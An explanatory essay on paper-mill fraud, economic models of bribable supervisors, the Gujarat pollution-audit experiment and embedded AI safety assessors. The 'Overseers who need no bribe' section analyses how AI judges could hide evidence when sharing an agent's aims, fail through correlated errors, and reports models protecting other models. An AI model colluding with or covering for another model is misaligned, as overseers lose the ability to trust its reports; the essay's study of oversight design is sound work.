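By December 2023, Hindawi had retracted more than 8,000 papers that year, which Retraction Watch reported was more than it had ever seen from all publishers combined in a single year (*Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles*, 2023). Gao and colleagues put the total at 11,371 by March 20, 2024. The papers came from 51 journals, and all but 31 of the papers had definitely appeared in special issues. Papers were retracted an average of 526 days after publication.

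Wiley's losses grew as the number of retractions rose. Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Has Disappointing Third Quarter* reported that Hindawi's revenue fell by $9 million in the quarter when Wiley disclosed the pause, and that Wiley's shares dropped 16% on the news. By late 2023 the quarterly fall had reached $18 million, and Wiley expected to lose $35 million to $40 million over the financial year. Wiley also announced that it would drop the Hindawi name and absorb the journals, according to Retraction Watch's *Wiley to stop using Hindawi name amid $18 million revenue decline* (2023). Chemistry World's *Nineteen journals shut down by Wiley following delisting and paper mill problems* reports that Wiley closed 19 more journals in May 2024, all formerly Hindawi's.

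### Wiley's account and its critics'

Wiley has mostly blamed outsiders. In April 2023 its head of research wrote of "fraudulent outside editors that had subverted our processes and workflows". jamesclaims quotes this passage with some derision in *The Hindawi Files. Part 3*. Wiley's chief executive attributed the problem to "external misconduct by non-Wiley editors and reviewers". The white paper admits that people were trusted too much, but Gao and colleagues point out that it does not discuss whether Hindawi's own staff were negligent.

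The critics reply that the warnings were public. According to jamesclaims, readers had left more than 2,000 comments about Hindawi papers on PubPeer before August 2022, but both Wiley and Hindawi said that they did not actively monitor the site. The method was also already known. A physics and engineering journal had published an explanation of how special-issue scams work in December 2019, and the *Journal of Nanoparticle Research* described falling victim to one a year later, just before Wiley completed its purchase. Jamesclaims says that 20 months passed after the purchase before anyone at Wiley noticed. By Bennett's account, it was about 15 months, since the inquiry began in April 2022.

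To Wiley's credit, its investigators found papers that PubPeer readers had missed. Parashorea tomentella, a critic of the company, observed that most of the first papers it retracted had no reader comments. The company could see who had reviewed each paper, which exposed papers that looked unremarkable to outsiders. Wiley and Hindawi also warned other publishers about the people they had identified.

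The most damaging evidence concerns what Hindawi published after Wiley knew of the problem. Zhang found that papers kept appearing in special issues from November 2022 to January 2023, despite the pause. In March 2023, Hindawi published a paper handled by a guest editor whom an inquiry had already found to be an impostor. In July, one of the journals that had been closed in May published a paper it had accepted 604 days earlier. The last paper in Gao and colleagues' count came out on October 10, 2023, more than a year after Wiley announced the first mass retraction. A backlog explains some of the delay, but Hindawi had promised to reassess everything in it before publication.

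Zhang argues that being paid for every article weakened Wiley's incentive to control quality. No one has shown that staff knowingly let bad papers through for the money. The payments may have had a less direct effect, by making growth in the number of articles look like success when it was a symptom of the problem. About a year before promising to revitalize Hindawi, Wiley's chief executive praised its "highly efficient systems" and reported a 36% rise in the number of articles, at a time when paper mills were filling special issues with their papers.

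It is similarly unclear how much the guest editors knew. Elisabeth Bik, who investigates research misconduct, wrote in Science Integrity Digest's *Hindawi’s mass retraction of “Special Issues” papers* (2023) that they were either "asleep at the wheel" or perhaps knowingly looking away. Hindawi sent letters to several hundred guest editors barring them from editing for or publishing in its journals.

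### How much one guest editor let through

None of the cases here, including Hindawi, shows a single corrupt editor approving thousands of papers. Gao and colleagues could identify 658 editors who had handled the retracted Hindawi papers, and the highest count under one name is 417. Six others had more than 200 each (335, 311, 295, 285, 265 and 215), and over 200 editors had only one.

The top seven account for 2,123 retractions, or about 19% of the total. If Hindawi had turned all seven away at the start, more than 9,200 of the retracted papers would have remained, even if the mills had not found replacements, which they probably would have. Parashorea tomentella calls individual guest editors "interchangeable and replaceable" and is more interested in the mills' dealings with publishers.

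The figure of 417 counts papers under one guest editor's name, which may not correspond to one person. The name with 285 retractions was that of a doctoral student in Hong Kong. According to the university's inquiry, someone had stolen the student's identity, and the student had known nothing of Hindawi's emails about two special issues. An impostor could use several names this way, so one person may have passed more than 417 papers without anyone knowing. The count could also overstate a guest editor's wrongdoing, since an honest editor might have accepted papers because of fake reviews.

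The numbers are smaller at PLOS ONE. The most prominent of the 45 flagged editors had 52 retractions, and the busiest had accepted 852 papers in total, including good ones. The counts in the thousands are all totals for groups, journals or whole programmes.

| What the count covers | Papers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The Hindawi guest editor with the most retractions | 417 | Retracted |
| The top seven Hindawi guest editors together | 2,123 | Retracted |
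| One journal at the publisher Sage | More than 1,500 | Retracted |
| A network of about 35 authors that Frontiers reported | 122 at Frontiers, more than 4,000 elsewhere | Retracted at Frontiers, under suspicion elsewhere |
| Hindawi's special issues | 11,340 | Retracted |
| Five journals that the broker ARDA advertised | 20,638 | Everything the journals published, good or bad |

The Sage figure comes from Retraction Watch's *A new journal record*, which describes an investigation into the *Journal of Intelligent and Fuzzy Systems*. Richardson and colleagues downloaded the complete archives of the five journals in the last row. They regard two of the five as hijacked, meaning that a mill has taken complete control of a once legitimate journal. Hijacking is the extreme case of compromise, because the mill no longer has to avoid honest editors. Across the five journals, the share of articles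 outside the journal's stated subject ranged from 34% to 98.7%. Another example of such a mismatch comes from ARDA's list, where a journal supposedly about HIV/AIDS care published an article on roasting hazelnuts. Some of the articles in the five archives may not be fraudulent.

The size of a special issue probably helps explain why one editor's total stays in the hundreds. Hindawi's 468 affected issues contained an average of about 24 retracted papers each, so an editor would need roughly 17 such issues to reach 417, and someone may well notice before then. A mill can more easily recruit or invent another guest editor than push more papers through the same name.

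This limits what a publisher can achieve by looking for its worst individual editors. Of the 53 Hindawi editors whom Richardson and colleagues flagged for retractions, six stood out at more than one journal. But their test would miss most guest editors with a single retraction. Hindawi made more progress by searching for reviewers and editors who kept appearing together, which can expose a network even if each member handles only a few papers.

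### Where the mills went next

Hindawi expected the mills to move elsewhere. Bennett told Retraction Watch in 2022 that closing a ring at one publisher "can simply move the problem to others". In its April 2023 statement, Hindawi wrote that securing one journal would only encourage mills to find another target. There is some good evidence for this view, though it is also convenient for a publisher in trouble because it spreads the blame across the industry.

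The clearest evidence of brokers moving between journals comes from ARDA, because it advertises the journals where it guarantees publication. Richardson and colleagues used archived copies of ARDA's website to track its list of journals over six years. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024, and 188 journals appeared on it at some point. ARDA's customers want journals that the big databases index, since many institutions give no credit for anything else. After the database Scopus dropped a group of ARDA's journals in 2020 and 2021, ARDA took them all off its site in May 2021 and later replaced them with others, a practice the researchers call journal hopping.

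Scopus eventually stopped indexing 13 of the 39 Scopus-indexed journals that ARDA was advertising in 2020 (33.3%), compared with 0.5% of all the journals it indexed that year. ARDA still listed more than 70 journals from 2021 onwards. Scopus and the Web of Science each drop around a hundred journals a year, about a tenth of the number that publish suspected mill papers, so a broker that loses one journal has many others to try.

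In July 2025, the Swiss publisher Frontiers announced the retraction of 122 articles from five of its journals. Frontiers prints reviewers' names, and the inquiry began when a reader noticed that a reviewer of one paper appeared to have an undisclosed conflict of interest. Staff then traced the authors' other papers and coauthors and found a network of about 35 authors, according to *Frontiers' Research Integrity team uncovers peer review manipulation network* (2025). Seven other publishers had published more than 4,000 of the network's articles. Most of the 122 dated from 2022, when Frontiers did not verify reviewers' and editors' declarations of interest. It has since added this check to its screening software.

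Retraction Watch's *Frontiers to retract 122 articles, links thousands in other publishers’ journals* gives the example of a researcher who helped edit one of the themed collections and also reviewed a paper in it. The researcher had previously written a paper with one of the reviewed paper's authors. Frontiers said it could not determine whether everyone involved had known about the misconduct.

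Only about 3% of the network's suspect papers were with Frontiers. That figure needs some caution, because the 4,000 are articles Frontiers thinks deserve scrutiny, and it has an obvious interest in showing that its competitors were affected too. If the figure is roughly right, though, this network had little need to migrate, because it was already working with eight publishers at once and losing any one of them would have stopped only part of its output.

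The problem has continued in 2026 at Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers. Besides the retractions at *Science of the Total Environment*, Elsevier has retracted 120 papers since June from guest-edited issues of the *International Journal of Biological Macromolecules*. Its notices cite "systematic, coordinated, and widespread manipulation" of peer review, according to Retraction Watch's *Biology journal pulls 100+ articles and counting from special issues*. Elsevier says it learned of possible manipulation in 2025 and has since tightened its checks on guest editors. The British publisher BMJ has retracted all but one article in a special issue of its *Journal of Medical Genetics*. The journal's editor-in-chief said the collection was out of scope and that the journal had accepted it under an earlier editorial regime, according to Retraction Watch's *BMJ retracts most of a special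 issue for ‘compromised’ peer review*.

Most of the papers that Elsevier retracted from the *International Journal of Biological Macromolecules* came out in 2024 and 2025, after Hindawi had closed journals and tightened its checks, which fits the idea that mills moved there from Hindawi. This is weak evidence, because nobody has traced the same people from Hindawi to Elsevier, and mills may have been attracted to the journal for reasons unrelated to Hindawi. The journal published nearly 5,000 articles in 2023 and over 9,600 in 2024, and Elsevier did not answer Retraction Watch's question about the increase.

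Outside critics and the publisher again found problems in largely different papers. Fabian Wittmers, a biologist at Oregon State University, has reported 352 suspect articles to the journal since April 2025. Elsevier has retracted one of them for manipulated peer review and 11 for other reasons. Some of the remaining 340 may not deserve retraction, but a publisher that looks mainly for manipulated reviews can easily miss papers with faults in the text and images.

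## The economic model of a supervisor who can be bought

PLOS ONE's editors and Hindawi's guest editors were mostly unpaid. They earned nothing by rejecting a fabricated paper, so a paper mill did not have to offer them much to accept one. Since the 1980s, economists have studied what it costs a principal to make an overseer refuse such offers. Much of this work builds on Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (1996), Kofman and Lawarrée credit Tirole with the first study of bribes in a three-level hierarchy.

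### Who knows what, and who moves when

The three levels are a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The agent does the work, and the supervisor (an intermediate overseer) looks for evidence about it. In Tirole's version, the principal owns a firm and the agent is a worker who privately knows how productive they are. A highly productive worker can reach an ordinary target with little effort, so they would like to pass for an unproductive one. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the worker's productivity and sometimes finds nothing. When the supervisor reports finding nothing, the principal can't tell whether that is true or the supervisor is hiding proof.

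Slightly simplified, events happen in this order:

1. The principal announces what it will pay the supervisor and the agent, depending on the agent's output and the supervisor's report.
2. The agent learns its own productivity. The supervisor either obtains evidence or doesn't, and the agent knows which.
3. If the evidence is damaging, the agent can offer the supervisor a side payment to hide it. The principal doesn't see this offer.
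4. The agent does the work, and the supervisor either hands over the evidence or reports having found nothing.
5. The principal pays both of them as announced, and the agent makes any side payment it promised.

The same structure fits a paper mill facing an editor, or a factory facing a pollution auditor it pays, as factories did in Gujarat, India. Tirole assumes that the supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it, which protects innocent agents from false accusations. He also assumes that the supervisor and the agent keep their bargain, although no court would enforce it. That is pessimistic, since real conspirators sometimes cheat each other. But people who expect to deal with each other again, like the 19 editors in the PLOS ONE cluster, have good reason to keep their word.

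### What an honest report costs

Let G be the agent's gain if the evidence stays hidden. The agent will pay up to G to hide it, but the supervisor may value the payment at less than it costs the agent. For example, a paper mill that rewards an editor with coauthorship gives up a slot it could have sold, and the editor may not value the slot as highly as a customer would. Tirole's later work with Jean-Jacques Laffont allows for such losses. If a share k of the payment's value reaches the supervisor, the best possible bribe is worth kG. The supervisor then reports truthfully if the reward for reporting evidence, R, satisfies

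R ≥ kG.

Suppose hiding the evidence is worth 100 to the agent, and the supervisor receives 60% of the value of any side payment. The largest bribe the agent would pay is then worth 60 to the supervisor, so the principal must offer a reward of at least 60.

Re-checks make honesty cheaper. Suppose the principal re-checks a share q of the cases in which the supervisor reported nothing, and imposes a penalty F for hidden evidence. The condition becomes

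R + qF ≥ kG.

With a 10% chance of a re-check and a penalty of 300, a supervisor who takes a bribe expects to lose 30, so the necessary reward falls from 60 to 30. This assumes that the re-check comes too late to affect the agent. If the re-check also cost the agent the 100, hiding the evidence would be worth only 90 to the agent on average, and a reward of 24 would be enough. But a penalty requires someone to punish, and an impostor who edits a special issue under a stolen name loses little more than that name, so the penalty F is close to zero.

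A reward that was high enough when the principal set it can become too low as the stakes grow. The table holds the 10% re-check rate and the penalty of 300 constant.

| What hiding evidence is worth to the agent | Value of the best bribe to the supervisor | Reward needed | Result if the reward stays at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 0 | Honest report |
| 100 | 60 | 30 | Honest report, but only just |
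| 200 | 120 | 90 | Agent pays about 100 and keeps about 100 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 570 | Agent pays about 100 and keeps about 900 |

The supervisor's price stays at about 100 however much the agent has at stake. In the bottom row, even re-checking every case would not be enough, because a guaranteed penalty of 300 plus the reward of 30 outweighs a bribe only when the stakes are 550 or less. AI developers could face this problem if raters' pay stays the same while the models they rate take on more valuable work.

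If supervisors can forge evidence, raising the reward may lead the principal to pay for false accusations. Suppose re-checks expose forged evidence as often as hidden evidence, with the same penalty. Forging is then profitable whenever R is more than qF, which is 30 in the example. At a stake of 100, a reward of exactly 30 deters both hiding and forging evidence. At a stake of 200, no reward deters both, because the reward must be at least 90 to prevent bribes and at most 30 to prevent false accusations. The principal would have to double the re-check rate to 20% and the reward to 60.

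### Adding a second auditor

Tirole's model has only one supervisor. In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993), the principals are shareholders who can use two kinds of auditor to check the agent, a manager with private information. An internal auditor costs nothing but may collude with the manager, while an external auditor is expensive and is assumed never to collude. The paper shows that under the best contract, the shareholders may send in the external auditor at random.

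The worked example suggests why random re-checks can be enough to deter bribery. At a re-check rate of 20%, the expected penalty is 60, which offsets the best bribe without any reward, so the principal has no reason to re-check more often. The principal pays a reward only when a supervisor reports evidence, but it pays for re-checks on clean reports, which are usually much more common. If 10% of cases produce evidence, re-checks save money only if each one costs less than about 33. Otherwise, it is cheaper to pay the full reward of 60 each time a supervisor reports evidence.

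Kofman and Lawarrée find that the harshest possible punishment for the manager does not work best, even if auditing is free, because a manager who faces a harsher punishment will pay a larger bribe to avoid it. In the example without re-checks, a fine that raises the agent's stake from 100 to 150 also raises the reward the supervisor must receive from 60 to 90.

The threat of an audit must also be believable. If the threat works, supervisors report honestly and re-checking their reports wastes money, so the principal is tempted to skip the audit. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) find that when the principal can't commit to auditing, an auditor whose independence is fairly easy to compromise can be useless, even with very stiff sanctions on fraud.

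An incorruptible outsider may not exist. In their prisoner's dilemma paper, Kofman and Lawarrée instead have the principal send two bribable supervisors to check the same agent. If their reports differ, the one who told the truth can prove it and collects a reward, while the liar pays a penalty. Side payments lose no value in their model, so an agent with 100 at stake can offer each supervisor at most 50. If the reward and the penalty are both above 50, each supervisor does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. The reports then agree, so the principal never pays the reward, but it does have to pay for two supervisors.

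Sending the second supervisor only some of the time would be cheaper, but Kofman and Lawarrée show that collusion then survives if the principal always or never tells supervisors whether they are first or second. The principal can stop collusion by sometimes telling the second supervisor that they are second. A supervisor who is told this knows that a colleague has already taken a bribe, and can be sure of a reward for exposing it. The agent can't afford to match that reward because it has already paid one bribe.

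The two supervisors must not be able to communicate. Kofman and Lawarrée note that collusion becomes more likely if the supervisors play the same game repeatedly. Hindawi's reviewers could not check each other in this way when one paper mill controlled all of them.

Rewarding supervisors for refusing bribes is wasteful if most of them are honest anyway. In Kofman and Lawarrée's *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996), the principal can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones and has to reward both, so tolerating some bribery can be cheaper. Suppose each piece of hidden evidence costs the principal L, and a share s of the evidence reaches dishonest supervisors. Without re-checks, paying everyone the reward of 60 is worthwhile only if sL is more than 60. If one supervisor in 400 is dishonest and the principal assigns work at random, L must be more than 24,000. If producers of bad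 work steer half of it to that supervisor, the threshold falls to 120.

### Keeping the supervisor's price secret

A bribe is a trade, and trades often fail when one side doesn't know the other's price. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2018) proposes using this against corruption by secretly varying what supervisors stand to lose. In its model, the principal catches a lying supervisor with probability q, and the supervisor then loses their wage w. A supervisor will therefore accept any bribe above qw.

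Suppose a crime earns the agent 50, prosecution would cost the agent 100, and the principal catches 10% of lies. If every supervisor earns 500, a bribe costs the agent at least 50. That uses up the whole profit from the crime, so the agent has no reason to commit it. The principal could make bribery itself unprofitable by paying 1,000, but it doesn't need to pay that much to deter the crime.

Now suppose half of the supervisors earn 500 and half earn nothing, and the agent can't tell which kind it faces. A bribe of 50 still uses up the agent's profit. A bribe of almost nothing succeeds half the time, for a gain of 50, and fails half the time, for a loss of 50. Either way the agent gains nothing on average, but the average wage has fallen from 500 to 250.

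Spreading the wages out does even better. If the crime earns the agent π and prosecution costs K, the lowest average wage that deters the crime is

(π/q) × [1 − ((K − π)/π) × ln(K/(K − π))].

With the numbers above, this is about 153. Half of the supervisors still earn nothing, and the rest earn various amounts up to 500.

Real supervisors may resent such differences in pay. Ortner and Chassang suggest instead varying how closely the principal watches each supervisor, which makes no difference to an honest one. They compare this to Operation Ampscam in New York City, in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who couldn't tell whether an inspector was an undercover officer had the same problem as the agent in the model.

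The scheme fails if supervisors can prove to agents how much they earn. It can also backfire if supervisors already differ in ways that agents can't see, such as how guilty a bribe would make them feel. A fixed wage is best if supervisors are more numerous at each higher level of reluctance, because cutting one supervisor's wage then raises the chance that a bribe succeeds by more than raising another's wage lowers it. Random wages are best if supervisors instead become scarcer at each higher level, so secrecy is most useful where many supervisors would be cheap to bribe.

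A principal that doesn't know which case it is in can't find out by counting reports of crime, because the number may fall either when there is less crime or when more supervisors take bribes. Ortner and Chassang solve this by comparing supervisors who already have different wages. Suppose most earn 500, while two equally small groups earn 400 and 600. If those two groups together report crime more often than the supervisors earning 500, spreading wages slightly more widely would reduce crime.

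### When another overseer helps

Overseers may also fail because investigating takes a lot of effort. *Oversight and Hierarchies* (Landa and Le Bihan, 2015) leaves out bribery and studies this problem in government, where voters depend on a chain of politicians and officials to supervise one another. In the model, the principal can't investigate. It sees only whether a policy succeeds and whom each overseer keeps or fires, and it can punish only by firing the overseer at the top. Each overseer decides whether to keep the one below, and the lowest decides whether to keep the agent.

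With a single overseer, the agent will never work hard in both good and bad conditions, no matter how much the principal pays. Suppose hard work succeeds 80% of the time in good conditions and 40% in bad ones. To give the overseer a reason to investigate, the principal has to judge it by whether its decision matched the outcome. For example, the principal might keep an overseer who kept a successful agent or fired an unsuccessful one. If this overseer finds the agent working hard in bad conditions, it has a 60% chance of keeping its job by firing the agent and a 40% chance by keeping it. It therefore fires the agent, who expects this and so doesn't work hard in bad conditions.

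A second overseer above the first can solve this. The principal judges the upper overseer by the outcome, and the lower one can reward hard work without risking its own job. The lower overseer still has a reason to investigate, because the upper one will fire it if the upper one learns nothing, and is more likely to learn the facts if the lower one investigates. Adding more overseers can even reduce the total wage bill if they can investigate cheaply enough.

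But if the new overseer's pay is too low to make investigating worthwhile, those below lose their reason to investigate, and the agent stops working hard. The chain also fails when hard work usually succeeds even in bad conditions, because the top overseer can assume success without looking. Claude Code users who approve a long stream of mostly harmless commands are in a similar position. Better information can also do harm, because if upper overseers can easily learn the facts when those below them haven't, the lower overseers have less reason to look.

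Landa and Le Bihan's paper is a draft with some proofs missing. Their remedy for laziness also looks vulnerable to bribery. Under this remedy, the lower overseer's job no longer depends on its verdict about the agent, so in Tirole's terms its reward for an honest report is zero, and even a tiny bribe would change its verdict. A principal facing both laziness and bribery would also need to reward or re-check the verdict itself.

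### Overseers who need no bribe

These models assume that supervisors want something the principal can give them or take away. That is true of human raters, but an AI judge may not want any payment. This could be an advantage, because if the judge values nothing the agent offers, k is zero and the judge has no reason to hide evidence. But rewards and penalties wouldn't motivate the judge either. A developer can train a model to report problems, but training shapes the model's habits in advance rather than giving it a reward to weigh against an offer, and those habits may not carry over to cases unlike those in training.

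The model's conclusions change more if the overseer shares the agent's aims. Suppose the overseer values the agent's gain at a share a of what it is worth to the agent. It will then hide the evidence, without any bribe, if

aG > R + qF.

If a is 60%, the numbers are the same as in the bribery example, but several of the remedies no longer work. Secret wages don't help because they only make a bargain harder to reach, and here there is no bargain. Two supervisors who both want the agent to succeed won't expose each other for a reward that neither of them values, and an investigator has no payment to trace. In experiments, some AI models have protected other models without any deal between them.

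Tirole treats a failure to find evidence as bad luck, but AI judges built on the same model can make correlated errors, which no reward will correct. If two judges miss the same evidence, their reports agree, and in Kofman and Lawarrée's scheme the principal would take that agreement as a sign of honesty. A re-check can still find what both judges missed or hid if the checker shares neither their blind spots nor their aims.

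## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: an experiment on who hires the inspector

Factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tried several of the economists' remedies together on working auditors and took this choice away from about half of the factories in the study. The auditors of those factories became much more truthful, and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution. Anthropic and OpenAI chose the outside assessors now working inside them, as the Gujarat factories had chosen their auditors.

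### Readings just under the limit

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. Its own inspections had failed to keep pollution within legal limits, so in 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit as well. An audit firm visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, took air and water samples, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator. The regulator was the principal and the audit firm was its intermediate overseer, but the plant hired the firm.

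The system's safeguards limited an audit team to 15 plants a year, barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator decertify a firm that filed false reports. But firms still had an incentive to be lenient, because a reputation for leniency would attract customers and reporting violations would probably drive them away.

Many auditors charged too little to have taken all the required samples. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimate that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

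The researchers had engineering colleges repeat the auditors' measurements at a sample of plants to find out how false the reports were. One pollutant they measured was suspended particulate matter, the small particles and droplets in boiler smoke, which has a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit and only 7% exceeded it. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

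The re-checks showed that the true readings did not bunch under the limit as the auditors' reported readings did. They would have if plants had spent just enough on filters to pass, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that plants could barely meet. The re-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. An auditor has no reason to hide those, so some auditors had probably written down a safe-looking number without measuring.

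Across all the pollutants, auditors reported about 84.5% of readings as within the limit, but the re-checks found only 55.7% within it. The regulator punished plants when it had evidence against them. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or power to about 10% of the plants at least once, so a false report could be worth a lot to a plant.

### The four changes and their results

The study covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 in a treatment group and left 240 under the old system. The treatment had four parts:

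1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds but got no warning of a visit. The colleges never audited this class of plant themselves.
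4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The researchers scored accuracy by subtracting the re-check's reading from the auditor's for each pollutant and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the re-check readings, which put all the pollutants on one scale. They averaged these differences separately for water and air, then averaged the two results. An auditor whose readings matched the re-checks would score 0, and one who understated pollution would score below 0.

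The treatment removed most of the false reporting. Under the old system, the share of readings within the limit was 28.8 percentage points higher in auditors' reports than in the re-checks. The treatment cut this gap by 23.4 points, or 81%. Auditors under the old system also understated pollution levels by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the treatment cut that by nearly 70%.

Some suspicious readings remained, as the figures for particulate matter show.

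| Share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants in the treatment group | 39% | 14% |

The most revealing comparison involves firms that worked under both systems at once, as 15 of the 34 audit firms did in the second year. When the same firm audited both kinds of plant, its readings were 18 points less likely to show compliance at the treatment plants. These plants were, if anything, slightly cleaner, so the difference can't reflect worse pollution. The firms evidently knew how to produce an honest report and did so much more often when the plant wasn't the customer. (A direct comparison of these firms' readings with the re-checks points the same way, but the sample is small enough that chance could explain it.)

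About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. For scale, one standard deviation of biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic pollution in water, was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment. The legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre.

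This result is less certain than the change in reporting. The confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.40 standard deviations, and a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate, to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

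Only the worst polluters cleaned up, probably because an honest audit was unlikely to bring severe penalties for a plant slightly over the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases with readings below 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases with readings over ten times the limit.

### Which part of the package worked

Every plant in the treatment group got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and some parts would probably have failed on their own. Auditors could have taken a higher fee without doing more work if nobody re-checked them. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have stayed valuable despite the re-checks.

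Auditors reported higher pollution at treatment plants from the start of the first year, before any pay depended on accuracy, so some combination of the first three parts must have had an effect. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution at treatment plants rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. Duflo and colleagues take this as evidence that the bonus helped. But the researchers explained the bonus scheme to auditors by scoring their first-year readings, so this feedback may have contributed too.

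The bonus was also small compared with what some plants had at stake. An auditor could lose at most 17,500 rupees (about $350) per audit for inaccuracy, and a plant facing disconnection could surely have offered more. Under the theory of bribed supervisors, the accuracy pay alone would not have been enough to stop bribery. Auditors may have been more afraid of losing their certificates, or plants may have been wary of offering money to an auditor they had not picked.

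The higher fee alone is unlikely to explain the result. Treatment auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per audit than plants usually paid, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an extra 26,000. Tentative evidence suggests that the re-checks mattered. Near the end of the trial, the researchers began re-checking plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors whose work at one of these plants had recently been re-checked reported more accurately at such plants afterwards.

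Two years is too short to show whether the improvement would last. Duflo and colleagues warn that the re-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors, which would recreate the original problem one level up. The money also came from a research fund, so a permanent version would need another source, such as a levy on the plants. The researchers tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300 from lower pollution, but these figures rest on strong assumptions. In every other audit market they knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

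### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An AI developer is the principal when it checks its own models. When outsiders assess the developer's safety practices, the developer is in the factory's position and the public is the principal, because it wants to know how dangerous the models are. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise that month.

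Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun working with this access. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable but says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators can look at this material and tell the public their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

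In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

- Apollo Research is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers. Its team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
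- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot on site.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

The companies chose all of these assessors themselves, as in Gujarat, but their choices look better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives OpenAI credit for voluntarily picking credible partners. A company that wanted only a flattering report could have found a more obliging assessor.

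METR took no payment from Anthropic for its first assessment under the new arrangement, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It did get free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Without a fee, METR lacks the Gujarat auditors' most obvious motive for being lenient.

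A company can still reward an assessor with access. Nobody can examine an unreleased model without its developer's permission, and OpenAI's first pilots last only weeks or months. The company told NPR that it expects "to deepen these relationships over time" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). An assessor who hopes to be invited back has some reason to avoid displeasing the company, much as an audit firm in Gujarat had reason to please a plant that might rehire it. There is no evidence that any of these assessors has softened a finding for this reason.

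Goodfire's position is the most awkward. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable without being acquired. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public little independent information about OpenAI.

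### Redactions, delays and restricted access

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the METR team's conclusions. However, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did this to keep back confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

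That is a reasonable motive, since details of how to speed up AI research could intensify the race between companies. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the points where the evidence matters most. They can at least see where they are relying on it, because METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Readers of a Gujarat audit had no warning that a number was invented.

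METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts the company's view that the risk of catastrophe from its models in July was low, but says the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. An assessor under Anthropic's control would be unlikely to publish that. The disagreement is fairly mild, though, and a better test will come when METR finds something that would be costly for Anthropic to fix.

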